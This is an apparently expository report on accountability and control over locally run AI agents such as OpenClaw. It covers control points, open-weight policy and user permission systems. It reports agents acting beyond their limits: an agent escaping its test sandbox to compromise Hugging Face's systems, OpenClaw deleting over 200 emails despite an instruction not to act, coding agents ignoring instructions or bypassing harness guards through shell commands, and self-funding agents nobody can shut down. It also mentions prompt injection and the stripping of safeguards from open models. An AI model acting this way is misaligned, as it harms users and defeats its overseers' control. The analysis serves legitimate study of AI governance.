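# Democratic accountability over AI agents that many people run for themselves

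## What a locally run AI agent is and what democratic accountability asks of it

An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans and takes actions, such as sending messages or changing files, with little or no human approval of each step. In the first years of widespread AI use, most people used a model through a company's website or app. The company ran the model, kept the records and could change the service for everybody at once. Since the end of 2025, free software has let individuals run agents on their own computers and connect them to their email, files and accounts. Anyone may copy and alter that software, and some of the models it uses are public files that their makers cannot take back.

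Democratic accountability over such agents means that their users, the people they affect and the wider public can learn what the agents do, judge it and make somebody answer for it. Regulators have usually governed a technology through the company that provides it. When people run agents for themselves, that company may have a smaller role or none. Who is left to answer for an agent depends on how its parts fit together.

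### From a message to an action

The best-known agent of this kind is OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that people install on their own machines. When the project released version 2.0 in August 2026, it gave an everyday example of the agent's use. Your brother texts to ask which iPad you bought for your father. Instead of searching your old email for the receipt, you tell the agent that your brother has written and ask it to find the answer and send it to him.

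A locally run AI agent consists of two pieces of software, a model and a harness. The model is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text but cannot open a mailbox on its own. The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, memory, tools and permissions. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) use the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and hold that the harness shapes an agent's behavior in use more than the model does.

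OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, a page of the project's documentation, describes how the agent handles a request. The request arrives through an ordinary chat app. The Gateway, a program that runs continuously on the user's computer or a rented server, receives the request and matches it to a session, meaning a conversation with its stored history. The harness then assembles a prompt for the model, which retains nothing between calls. The prompt contains OpenClaw's base instructions, descriptions of the available skills (explained below) and several plain text files from the user's folder. AGENTS.md holds operating rules, MEMORY.md holds lasting facts, and SOUL.md sets the agent's tone and personality. Anyone who can edit a text file can therefore change how the agent behaves.

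The harness sends the briefing and the request to the model. The model usually replies with a structured instruction to use a tool, such as searching the mailbox for "iPad receipt". The harness checks that the instruction has the right form for that tool, then runs the search with the user's own login. Small add-on programs called hooks can intercept the instruction and block it before it runs. The harness returns the search result to the model, which may issue another tool instruction. This cycle repeats until the model issues an instruction to message the brother, the only one that matters to anyone besides the user. The harness sends the message and saves a record of the whole exchange on the user's machine.

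The check on an instruction's form does not cover whether the action is a good idea, so a valid instruction can still attach the wrong receipt or go to the wrong contact.

An agent can also act without a new request. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes OpenClaw as a permanent background process that wakes on a timer and can read files, browse the web and send email while its owner sleeps. An instruction from last month, such as "tell me when the school writes", can trigger an action today.

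A skill is a reusable set of instructions for a task, sometimes with program code, that extends what the agent can do. According to All Things Open, users can write a skill themselves, install one that a stranger has published on a registry called ClawHub, or describe what they want and have the agent create it. The person who runs an agent may therefore depend on instructions that they have never read and that, if the agent created the skill, no human wrote.

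### Where OpenClaw came from and how far it has spread

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project. It took its present name at the end of January 2026, after four earlier names and a trademark complaint from the AI company Anthropic. By 15 February, some 600 people had contributed code and the project had 196,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share software (Willison, 2026). GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reported about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks as of 26 August, and called OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in the site's history.

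These numbers measure interest and only loosely measure use. A star is a bookmark, and a fork is a copy that its owner can alter independently but may never alter or even run. OpenClaw claimed "4.5 million new claws being born every week" in the July 2026 announcement of the OpenClaw Foundation. This figure isn't a reliable count of users, though it sounds more like one than stars or forks do, because the announcement does not define a claw and one person can start many and abandon them the same day.

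The software's design makes a better count difficult. According to OpenClaw's documentation, each installation by default contacts the Foundation once a day to check for updates and sends its version, operating system and processor type. It sends no prompts, messages or machine identifier, and users can turn the check off. Users can also opt in to sending anonymous statistics about the features they use. The makers can therefore only roughly estimate the number of installations, and they see little of what people do with them.

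The Foundation is an American non-profit. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 and still makes the project's main decisions, especially the technical ones. OpenAI is also a major donor, although the Foundation says that donors have no control over the project. Thousands of separate owners run OpenClaw, but one employee of a leading AI company has the final say over its code. The licence limits his control by letting anyone copy, change and redistribute the program, so dissatisfied users can develop their own version, called a fork, from the existing code.

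Version 2.0 had 933 contributors, and its first aim was to make installation easier. Set-up now starts with the model subscriptions or local models a person already has on the computer. The audience now extends well beyond programmers, which matters for any scheme that relies on owners understanding what they have switched on.

### Three arrangements that share the word "decentralised"

People use "decentralised" for arrangements that have little in common when something goes wrong.

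The most familiar arrangement is a local harness with a company's model. OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* explains that sessions, memory files and settings stay on the user's machine, but the text that the harness sends to the model goes to the servers of Anthropic, OpenAI or another provider. Chat services such as WhatsApp also store the messages that pass through them. In the iPad example, the model company would receive the text of the receipt. It could also refuse to serve the user or suddenly change the model.

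A fully local agent uses an open-weight model instead of the company's. A model consists of billions of numbers that training sets, called parameters or weights, and a fairly small program to run them. When a developer publishes the weights, as Meta has done with Llama and Alibaba with Qwen, everyone with suitable hardware can have a complete working copy. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* shows how little the harness has to change. The user starts a model on their own graphics card and sets the harness, OpenClaw, to send its briefings to an address on the same machine, in a format that imitates OpenAI's service.

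Anyone who has a model's weights can also alter them. Hu and Rong describe LoRA, a method that lets an individual adjust a model's behaviour on a single graphics card without any cloud provider knowing. Altered versions, including some with their safeguards removed, circulate within days of a release. The original developer can publish a better model but cannot recall the old one. An authority that monitors data centres also cannot see a Mac Mini in somebody's kitchen running a compressed model of 27 billion parameters. But such an agent still connects to outside services, such as WhatsApp, which carries any reply the agent sends through it.

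In the remaining arrangement, described in *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026), an agent runs on rented, anonymous computers and has its own funds. Networks pay strangers in digital tokens to lend out their machines. The agent's code runs in a sealed area of the processor, known as a trusted execution environment, where not even the machine's owner can read or change it. The agent also holds the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet there, and it pays for its own computing from that wallet. On Spore.fun, a platform launched in 2024, such agents issue their own tokens to raise money and start successor agents, and the people who deployed them cannot shut them down unilaterally.

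People place agents there mainly to earn money, according to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), which also mentions a study of Spore.fun that recorded extinctions as well as survivals. An agent that nobody can switch off can still run out of money. Hu and Rong's other main example is Truth Terminal, a bot created by the researcher Andy Ayrey. It obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and a token that its supporters launched was briefly worth $1 billion on paper. The example supports less than Hu and Rong suggest, because it shows that an agent can attract money but not that its creator had lost the power to stop it. Published examples of self-funding agents remain few and come from cryptocurrency experiments, whereas OpenClaw is now ordinary consumer software.

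### What accountability is

The most widely used definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. It defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator, an assembly or a user community. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An arrangement that lacks any of these elements may still be useful, but it is not accountability by this definition.

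Suppose that the agent, asked to tell the brother about the iPad, posts the whole receipt to a group chat of forty people, with the father's home address on it. Accountability would mean that the user has to explain to somebody (the father, a data protection authority, a judge) how this came about, that this forum can probe the explanation and reach a view, and that an apology, a payment or an order may follow. Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with this:

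- Control is the power to change or stop the agent. The user can shut the laptop and end the matter without explaining anything to anyone.
- Transparency is the availability of information. The saved record shows exactly what the agent posted, but if nobody may demand the record or ask about it, the user answers to no one.
- Responsibility is the quality of being rightly blamed or obliged. The user may be at fault for a careless instruction even if the father never learns where the message came from.

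The agent itself does not fill the actor's role. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) reaches that conclusion from a much graver case, in which an agent broke out of its test environment during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper argues that saying the model "went rogue" puts accountability in the wrong place. Accountability makes the use of authority attributable, open to review and consequential for whoever exercises it. Adjusting a model after an incident is engineering feedback, not accountability. Likewise, at home, adding a line about group chats to AGENTS.md may prevent the next mistake, but it does not give the father an explanation.

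### What makes it democratic, and for whom

A relation can meet all of Bovens's conditions without being democratic, as when an employee answers to a manager and the manager answers to shareholders. Accountability becomes democratic when the forum gets its authority from the people subject to its decisions, those people count as equals, and they can change both the standards and the officeholders. Hu and Rong set a similar test for rules that designers build into technical systems. Such rules must be legitimate, open to challenge and transparent, and must not subject some people to others' arbitrary power.

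Private software does not obviously need democratic accountability. Bovens wrote mainly about public authority, and a person sorting their own email holds none. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill set the classic limit on society's control over individuals, holding that they are sovereign over themselves up to the point where they harm others. Hu and Rong trace later claims to privacy and personal autonomy back to this idea. An agent that organizes its owner's photographs is a private matter by Mill's standard. But agents are useful mostly because they deal with other people on their owners' behalf, and this gives three groups a claim to some control over them.

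Operators, the people who set up and run agents, have the most direct claim, because the agent spends their money, reads their letters and speaks in their name. The Foundation promises them an AI that "answers to you and you alone". That promise is appealing as protection against meddling companies, but taken literally it leaves out everyone else.

Affected people never chose to run or use the agent. All Things Open reports that one developer's agent negotiated thousands of dollars off the price of a car by email while the developer slept. The affected person in that case was the seller. In February 2026 the news agency AFP examined profiles on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents act for their owners, and found at least one that used photographs of a Malaysian model without her consent. She had no settings to adjust, but she has a claim to have the profile removed, to learn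 who put it there and to obtain redress.

Citizens at large have a stake in the combined effects of many small acts. OpenClaw's maintainers faced one such effect when, according to GitHub, some contributors ran automated "software factories" that submitted hundreds of proposed changes each, and the volume threatened to overwhelm human reviewers. A single automated proposal does no harm, but the total can, so limiting the total calls for a common rule.

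These claims can conflict. The father in the example needs the agent's record to establish what happened, but that record also contains the user's private correspondence. An operator may want an agent to haggle without revealing that it is a machine, while sellers would like to know. A majority of citizens might require disclosure, but they might also ban a use that endangers only the operator who chose it. Democratic theory does not settle who should have the vote. One principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, and another gives it only to those bound by the resulting rule. When software crosses borders, the two principles give a say to different people. The model in Malaysia, for example, has no vote in the country where the operator or the website may be.

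All of these claims face three obstacles. The first is opacity, because agents act on private machines and leave private records, so outsiders, and often the operators too, cannot tell what an agent did or why. The second is a collective action problem, because each operator gains from a more permissive agent while the harms of many such agents fall on everybody, so one person's restraint achieves little. The third is divided responsibility, because the model's maker, the harness developers, the writer of a skill and the operator each contribute part of the action and can blame the others. In extreme cases, nobody can be identified or nobody can still stop the system.

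### Decentralisation as protection and as loss

The argument for running agents locally starts from the risks of relying on a company to host them. The OpenClaw Foundation describes today's AI as "locked in someone else's cloud, answering to someone else's interests". A company that hosts everyone's assistant can read what people write to it, change its behaviour without notice and cut off a person or a whole country. A government that wants to reach all those people need only put pressure on the company. A harness that accepts any model makes it easier to leave a provider, and an open-weight model on one's own machine removes the provider's power to withdraw it. Bovens counts preventing concentrations of power among the purposes of accountability, alongside democratic control, so the case for local agents shares some of accountability's aims.

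Advocates also say that decentralisation "democratises" AI, which usually means that it gives many people access. If everyone in a country owned an agent that obeyed its owner, the power of AI would be widely spread, but people would not yet have made any decisions together.

Hu and Rong, by contrast, argue that every major framework for governing AI, from the European Union's AI Act to the voluntary policies of companies such as Anthropic, assumes an identifiable developer, deployer or operator whom somebody can instruct and punish. Even the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models assume a named provider. Decentralisation removes that party. Modified models break the link between the original developer and the eventual use, and people can rework a harness in hours, faster than any licensing body could follow.

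That argument is convincing for agents that fund themselves on anonymous machines, but less so for OpenClaw on a home computer, where a person installed the program, pays for the electricity and can in principle receive a letter from a court. With home agents, the regulator loses the single party through which it could reach every user at once, and must deal instead with a very large number of private individuals, many without technical knowledge and some abroad. States govern millions of private car drivers through number plates, driving tests and roads where the police can see the traffic, but home agents have no settled equivalent of any of these. Where the local harness still depends on a company's model, both arguments weaken, because the company keeps much of its power over the user and the regulator can still contact the company.

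## Finding the points where a decentralised system can still be changed or stopped

An agent needs a model, a computer, a harness, accounts and usually money before it can do anything, and somebody supplies each of these. Any supplier may hold a control point, a place in the chain from model to action where someone can see, change or stop what the agent does. Hu and Rong divide the chain into six layers: the model, its training, the computing hardware, the harness, the agent's identity and its ownership. They draw each layer as a scale from one company in charge to nobody in charge. Somewhere along each scale, the people who held a control point lose it.

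### Who holds a lever in each layer

The company that trains a model has strong control over its use as long as it keeps the weights. It can choose its customers, as Anthropic did when it limited Claude Mythos to selected partners. It can also filter inputs and outputs, and close accounts. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these controls over that model. Hu and Rong cite a review by Casper and colleagues, who concluded that filters, use policies and central monitoring give no reliable assurance for open-weight models. The sites that host the files, such as Hugging Face, then have some control, though less than the company had. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), Hugging Face held more than two million public models by 2025, and its users were increasingly adding altered versions of existing ones. A host can delete a file, which makes the model harder to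 find, but copies on people's own disks remain.

Training a leading model from scratch takes enormous computing power, so a government can find the few companies that do it. Altering a finished model takes far less. Services such as Replicate and Tinker let customers adjust open-weight models on rented machines. These services can refuse a job, but they can't stop a customer from making the same adjustment on a graphics card at home. Hu and Rong also point to training runs that strangers carry out together over the public internet, which no single participant can halt. These runs are still small by the standards of the leading models. The largest example they give, Covenant-72B, has 72 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion according to the investor Tunguz.

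A company can stop an agent through its computing hardware if it runs the machine for the customer. A cloud company has the customer's account and can switch the machine off, but a shop that sells a Mac Mini can do nothing after the sale. An operator who starts with a cloud machine can also move the agent to a home computer when a regulator or the cloud company applies pressure. Hu and Rong think it is enough that this option exists and is getting cheaper.

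The maintainers of a harness decide its defaults, including which actions need approval, and can send a correction to everyone who accepts updates. They cannot change the harness for operators who decline the update or develop a fork.

Agents act through accounts, so they can be controlled through identity checks. A bank or a phone company can ask for proof of who is opening an account, and can close it later. This control is weaker when the agent uses a pseudonym such as a cryptocurrency address, because outsiders can trace its payments without learning whose it is, and it is lost when nothing links the agent to a person.

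Owners have the most obvious means of control, since they can rewrite the agent's instructions, withdraw its money or switch it off. Some projects divide this power among several people, who must sign jointly or vote with digital tokens. Few people take part in such votes and wealthy holders dominate them, but the group can still intervene. In the most extreme cases nobody has kept an override, and if the agent also pays its own bills, its backers cannot stop it by withdrawing their money.

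Hu and Rong argue that governance can fail even when no single layer is fully decentralised, because partial decentralisation across several layers compounds to produce a system that no one point of intervention can govern. That seems right for a whole population of agents. The opposite is mostly true of a single agent, which needs all its parts and stops when it loses any part it cannot replace. Cutting off a part is therefore about as effective as the part is hard to replace. If a model company closes an operator's account, the operator can connect OpenClaw to a competitor the same afternoon. Replacing a bank account, or an email address that everyone has used for ten years, is much more trouble.

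### The argument that rules addressed to people stop working

Hu and Rong make a larger claim about what they call normative address, which means governing by telling somebody what to do. Fines and prison terms work this way, and so do licences and impact assessments, which apply before anything has gone wrong. All of them need a person who receives the rule and acts on it. The argument has four steps:

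1. Rules addressed to people presuppose four things. There must be someone identifiable to receive the rule. Others must be able to detect whether that person complies. Some public body must have jurisdiction. And the person must be responsive, which includes being able to change what the system does by complying.
2. Decentralised AI can undermine each of these. People deploy agents anonymously. Sealed processors hide what runs on them. Activity moves to more permissive countries, as Bitcoin mining did after China banned it in 2021. And a system may go on running whatever its creator does.
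3. If there is nobody to address, or if addressing the right person has no effect on the system, the rule fails.
4. Governance must therefore act on the technical infrastructure beneath the agents and make some actions impossible instead of forbidding them.

The third step depends on two gaps. In an accountability gap, no identifiable person can be held responsible for the agent. This goes further than what philosophers call the problem of "many hands", where responsibility is divided among several people, because here there is nobody to divide it among. In an incapacitation gap, the authorities know who is responsible, and may even have imprisoned that person, but the person cannot change or stop the running system, perhaps because they gave up the means to do so. Either gap can occur alone. An anonymous owner, for example, may still be able to switch the agent off.

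The four conditions are a good checklist, and it is hard to see how a fine or a licence could work without them. The argument depends mostly on its second step, where the examples come largely from the far end of each scale. Hu and Rong acknowledge that many systems sit somewhere in between, and reply that partial decentralisation is enough to "unsettle" the conditions. But an unsettled condition may still hold well enough for a court to act on. Their own remedy also requires somebody to persuade or oblige chip makers, blockchain developers and certification bodies to build the constraints in, and Hu and Rong accept that these people remain within reach. Their argument therefore shows that a government has to look for somebody else to address when the operator is out of reach, not that rules addressed to people fail.

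### What happened to Tornado Cash

The main example of an incapacitation gap comes from cryptocurrency rather than AI. Tornado Cash, launched in 2019, is a set of smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain. People pay equal amounts of cryptocurrency into a shared pool and later withdraw them to a new address, which hides the link between payer and recipient. Its creators permanently gave up the power to change the core contracts. Criminals used it alongside people who wanted privacy. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a Liberty Street Economics post by two staff members of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, recounts that North Korean hackers sent it funds from a theft worth more than $600 million.

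The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering. Tornado Cash's contracts kept processing transactions. Hu and Rong conclude that punishment "had no causal purchase on the running code".

The program kept running unchanged after the sanctions, but most of its users left. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, counted deposits and withdrawals on three blockchains up to June 2025. Before the sanctions, the Ethereum blockchain alone averaged more than 3,800 deposits a week. Within a month, activity on all three had fallen by over 90 per cent, with the largest falls in the pools for the largest sums. People feared legal trouble, and each departure left fewer users to hide among, which gave the rest another reason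 to leave.

The count leaves out copies of Tornado Cash, so some users may have moved to those. *Regulating decentralized systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) likewise found a lasting fall in transactions and in the diversity of users, but it reports that net flows into most pools recovered to their earlier level or above it, whereas Cristodaro and colleagues found persistent outflows. The sanctions therefore fairly clearly drove people away, but it is less certain how much money they kept out.

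Even a program without an owner depends on intermediaries. On Ethereum, participants called proposers choose which batch of transactions to add next. Liberty Street Economics reports that some proposers consistently chose batches without transactions from Tornado Cash, one such program. The two largest proposers, who handled about 40 per cent of all batches, accepted batches with Tornado Cash transactions, even though these paid 15 to 23 per cent less in fees. The post attributes this to a belief in censorship resistance. Refusals by some proposers could not shut Tornado Cash down while others, including the largest, were willing to accept its transactions.

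The sanctions did not last. On 26 November 2024 a US appeals court held that the unchangeable contracts were not "property" under the sanctions laws, according to Levin, McDonald and colleagues in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*. The court reasoned that nobody could control the contracts or exclude anyone from using them, the law firm BCLP explains. The lack of control that creates the incapacitation gap had therefore protected the program in court. BCLP adds that the ruling would probably not cover a network over which some group keeps some control. The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2025) notified a lower court that it had taken Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. Cristodaro and colleagues saw at most a limited recovery over the next three months.

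The prosecutions of individuals continued. Pertsev left custody on bail, DL News reported, and his appeal was still under way in 2026, according to *Can Code Commit a Crime?* by the advocacy group DeFi Education Fund. In 2025 a US jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of a money-transmitting offence, which carries up to five years in prison according to DeFi Education Fund. The jury reached no verdict on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that a judge has moved the retrial on those charges to 26 April 2027.

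The case carries over to AI agents only in part. A mixer needs many users to work well, so frightening them away makes it less effective. An agent that funds itself doesn't need many users, but it does depend on people who supply the machines it runs on, pay it for its work and accept its money, and rules can still apply to those people.

### Which agents are really out of reach

An agent on a home computer largely meets two of Hu and Rong's four conditions. Its operator is usually identifiable through a model subscription, a phone number behind the chat account or at least an internet connection. A careful person can hide most of these traces, but anyone who wants an agent to sort their mail has to connect it to their mail account, which can identify them. The operator is also responsive, since they can stop the agent by closing the laptop.

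Detection is much harder, since the agent's records are private and a regulator may hear of a problem only if an affected person complains. Jurisdiction varies. A court can reach an operator in its own country, but the person the agent harmed may live in another. For ordinary personal agents, detection and jurisdiction are bigger obstacles than either gap.

OpenClaw collects so little information about its users that the number of operators who rely on a company's model is uncertain. Most seem likely to, because many people already pay for a subscription and the best open-weight models are too large for a home computer.

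Suppose an agent is haggling over a used car by email and keeps writing after the seller has asked it to stop. The table shows who could do something about it.

| Arrangement | Who can see what the agent does | Who can alter it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local harness with a company's model | The operator, in the saved record; the model company, in the text it receives; the email provider and the seller, in the messages | The operator; the model company, by changing the model; the harness maintainers, if the operator accepts their update | The operator; the model company, until the operator connects another model; the email provider, until the operator opens another account |
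| Fully local agent with an open-weight model | The operator; the email provider and the seller, in the messages | The operator, including the model itself; the harness maintainers, if the operator accepts their update | The operator; the email provider, until the operator opens another account |
| Self-funding agent on anonymous rented machines | The email provider and the seller, in the messages; anyone, in payments on a public blockchain | Whoever kept an override; in the extreme case, nobody | Whoever kept an override; otherwise no one person for certain, though the email provider can close its account and it may run out of money |

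In all three arrangements, the seller sees the messages but cannot alter the agent. Blocking the address ends the nuisance only for that seller. In the first two arrangements, a court could order the operator to stop, provided the seller can identify the operator.

The email provider can interrupt the agent in every arrangement, including the one where there may be no owner to contact. Ordinary internet services are therefore a durable control point, though hardly a democratic one. An email company can close the account of somebody who did nothing wrong, and neither that person nor the seller elected the company. Hu and Rong have the same worry about technical infrastructure. They think the companies and developers who control it are often less accountable to the public than the regulators they displace.

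### How far open-weight models trail, and what runs at home

A model company has the most power over agents while open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw, are clearly worse than its own. At the end of 2026, open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The research group Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests, estimates that the average lag since January is four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete and finds a lag of about 4.4 months.

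How far open-weight models lag depends on the skill and the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared models on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public scores may overstate how capable open-weight models are.

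All these figures describe the largest open-weight models, which do not fit on home hardware. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 would still fill about 1,400 gigabytes of memory. At the same compression, a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a Mac Mini. Gomes notes that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026, includes small models with compressed versions and official instructions for running them.

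An operator who runs a model at home therefore accepts a longer lag than the headline figures suggest. To use the best open-weight model, an operator has to rent powerful machines or buy access from a company that runs it, and that company can then change or withdraw the model. But many errands don't need the best model. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, concludes that leading open and closed models both manage tasks of under eight hours. Finding a receipt is far easier, and a much smaller model may be enough.

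### The dispute over restricting open weights

Once a model's weights are released, nobody can take them back, so some people want governments to prevent such releases for the most capable models. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

The case for restricting open-weight models starts with how easily people can remove their safeguards. Gomes reports a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples are enough and the work takes minutes. A company that runs a closed model can notice abuse, close the account and repair the weakness, but a mistake in releasing an open-weight model is permanent. The potential harm is also growing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.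 Open-weight models lag closed ones by six or seven months, which gives defenders some time to prepare for what closed models can already do. A ban would aim to give them more.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, replies that restricting AI without offering a supervised alternative may make it less safe. People who lose legal access may turn to smuggled hardware, foreign providers or unofficial copies, where nobody can audit them. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips past American export controls. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither concerns a ban on open weights or shows that evasion outweighs the use that a restriction prevents.

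Gomes also points out that the same attack on safeguards works on closed models whose makers let customers adjust them. Researchers did it through OpenAI's service with only ten examples and for less than 20 cents. This reply is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI could withdraw the adjusted model, which a publisher of open weights cannot do. Gomes is more persuasive about the limits of existing law. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on models trained with very large amounts of computing, and people who make only minor adjustments to a model do not take on a provider's duties. Removing safeguards takes so little computing that the people who do it do not take on those duties.

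The effect of an American ban depends largely on whether other countries would release equivalent models anyway. It would not bind Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, and it would do nothing about files that people already have. A ban that the United States and China agreed on would be far more effective, but it would also affect people in other countries, who would have had no vote on it. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, by a count that Gomes cites, and the United States alone has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance. For most other countries, open weights are one of the few ways to use advanced AI without depending on a foreign company.

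Gomes would instead allow wide distribution and put the safeguards in the hardware, with chips that can prove what they are running and limits on computing that lacks such proof. People who run agents at home would then have a check inside their own computers, which is close to what many of them left the cloud to avoid. Gomes acknowledges that this raises a civil liberties problem and that the computers people already own would lack the check.

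## Giving a non-expert working control over their own agent

An operator can nearly always stop a home agent by closing the laptop, but this also stops the useful work, and it comes too late if the operator notices the trouble only afterwards. Most people want finer control, such as letting an agent sort their mail but never delete any. For that, the operator must be able to state the limit, the software must turn it into a rule, something must enforce the rule while the agent works, and the operator must be able to change the rule or stop the agent later.

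*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let users set such limits for themselves. Many other proposals apply one policy to everyone who uses a product. For example, a maker might block an agent from sending passport details to any website except a recognised airline's. That policy obstructs someone who books through a specialist travel service, and it overrides the wishes of someone who never wants the details sent. Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Anthropic's Claude and Claude Cowork, and OpenAI's Codex and two modes of ChatGPT. Unlike OpenClaw, none of these is a harness that people can freely alter, but their makers face the same design choices.

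### Stating a limit and turning it into a rule

Six of the 21 proposals let users write their limits in ordinary language. Five offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never", much like the permissions on a phone. Three rely on security labels that mark information as public or private, two have users write rules in a set structure, and one accepts program code. The remaining five ask users nothing and predict from the request what the agent may do. (The numbers add up to 22 because one system offers both ordinary language and fixed choices.)

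Ordinary language is the easiest of these methods for a non-expert, but it must be translated into a formal rule before a program can check an action against it. In Sharma and Grossman's *AC4A* (2026), a user can type "grant access to calendar for July to see my schedule". A language model turns this into a formal permission, which the user reviews before it takes effect.

The review is necessary because translation can leave out constraints. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites AgentSpec, a system in which a language model wrote the rules and missed nearly 30 per cent of the necessary constraints. A user reading the rules may well spot a wrong one, but will find it much harder to notice that one is missing.

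Fixed choices avoid that translation, but the software still has to identify which of an agent's many tools each choice covers. If a user chooses "never" for deletion, it has to find the tools that delete things, and a tool's technical name may not reveal this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a program that uses a language model to label each tool by its consequences, based on the tool's name and description. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, using a set of tools that included many deliberately ambiguous ones. The program failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. When it labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, half of them received different action labels on different runs. Yan did not test misleading descriptions,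 which a skill from a stranger might have.

### Why an instruction to the model is not a boundary

Telling an agent what not to do, instead of setting rules, can fail. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent then deleted more than 200 emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to rush to the computer it was running on.

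Yue had sensibly tried the same arrangement on a test inbox first. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it worked there for weeks and she came to trust it. But her real inbox was much bigger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary omits an instruction, the model no longer has it. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts that Yue called her reliance on the small test a "rookie mistake". But few operators will know more about AI than she does, and a test on a small inbox could not have revealed a fault that appears only on a large one.

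Yue could have written her instruction into AGENTS.md, the file of operating rules that OpenClaw puts in the model's prompt. That should have protected it from compaction. But the model could still have failed to follow it, because a rule in AGENTS.md is only more text in the prompt. Wang and colleagues consider the equivalent files in Claude Code and Cursor, two popular coding agents, "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". An attacker can also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, and the model may follow those instead of the user's.

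Other users have had the same trouble. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that had damaged or leaked files or had a flaw that could let them do so. In 56 of the reports, the model had not followed an explicit instruction. The model had ignored the instruction in 38 of these, and the instruction had dropped out of its context in 28 (some reports involved both). Better models may ignore fewer instructions, but they still can't follow an instruction that the harness has dropped from their context.

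Most of the reports are complaints that programmers filed on GitHub, and nobody knows how many sessions went well. The counts therefore show how agents go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

### Putting the rule outside the model

A rule holds more firmly if ordinary program code enforces it. The harness sits between the model and its tools, so it can refuse every call to the delete tool, whatever the model has read or forgotten. Twelve of the 21 proposals in Michael and Roesner's survey enforce rules this way, and three of these also ask the user to make decisions. Most of the rest depend at least partly on AI. Some have a second model judge each action, and some have a model write the checking code. These checks are less predictable, and prompt injection can mislead them too.

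Enforcement by code can still fail if the code checks the wrong thing. Zhong and colleagues found that weaknesses in the harness contributed to 218 of their 290 reports, more than the model did (168). In 77 reports, the harness guarded its own file tools, but the model could reach the same files through operating system commands. In 52, the harness screened such commands by their wording, which works poorly because a command to delete a file can be worded in countless ways. A harness that blocks the standard delete command will miss a short Python program that does the same thing.

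Rules for an agent are more reliable when they limit its effects rather than specific commands. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files, in which a rule about a folder applies to every command that touches it. An email provider could similarly offer agents a login that can read and draft messages but not delete them. That limit would hold even if the harness failed.

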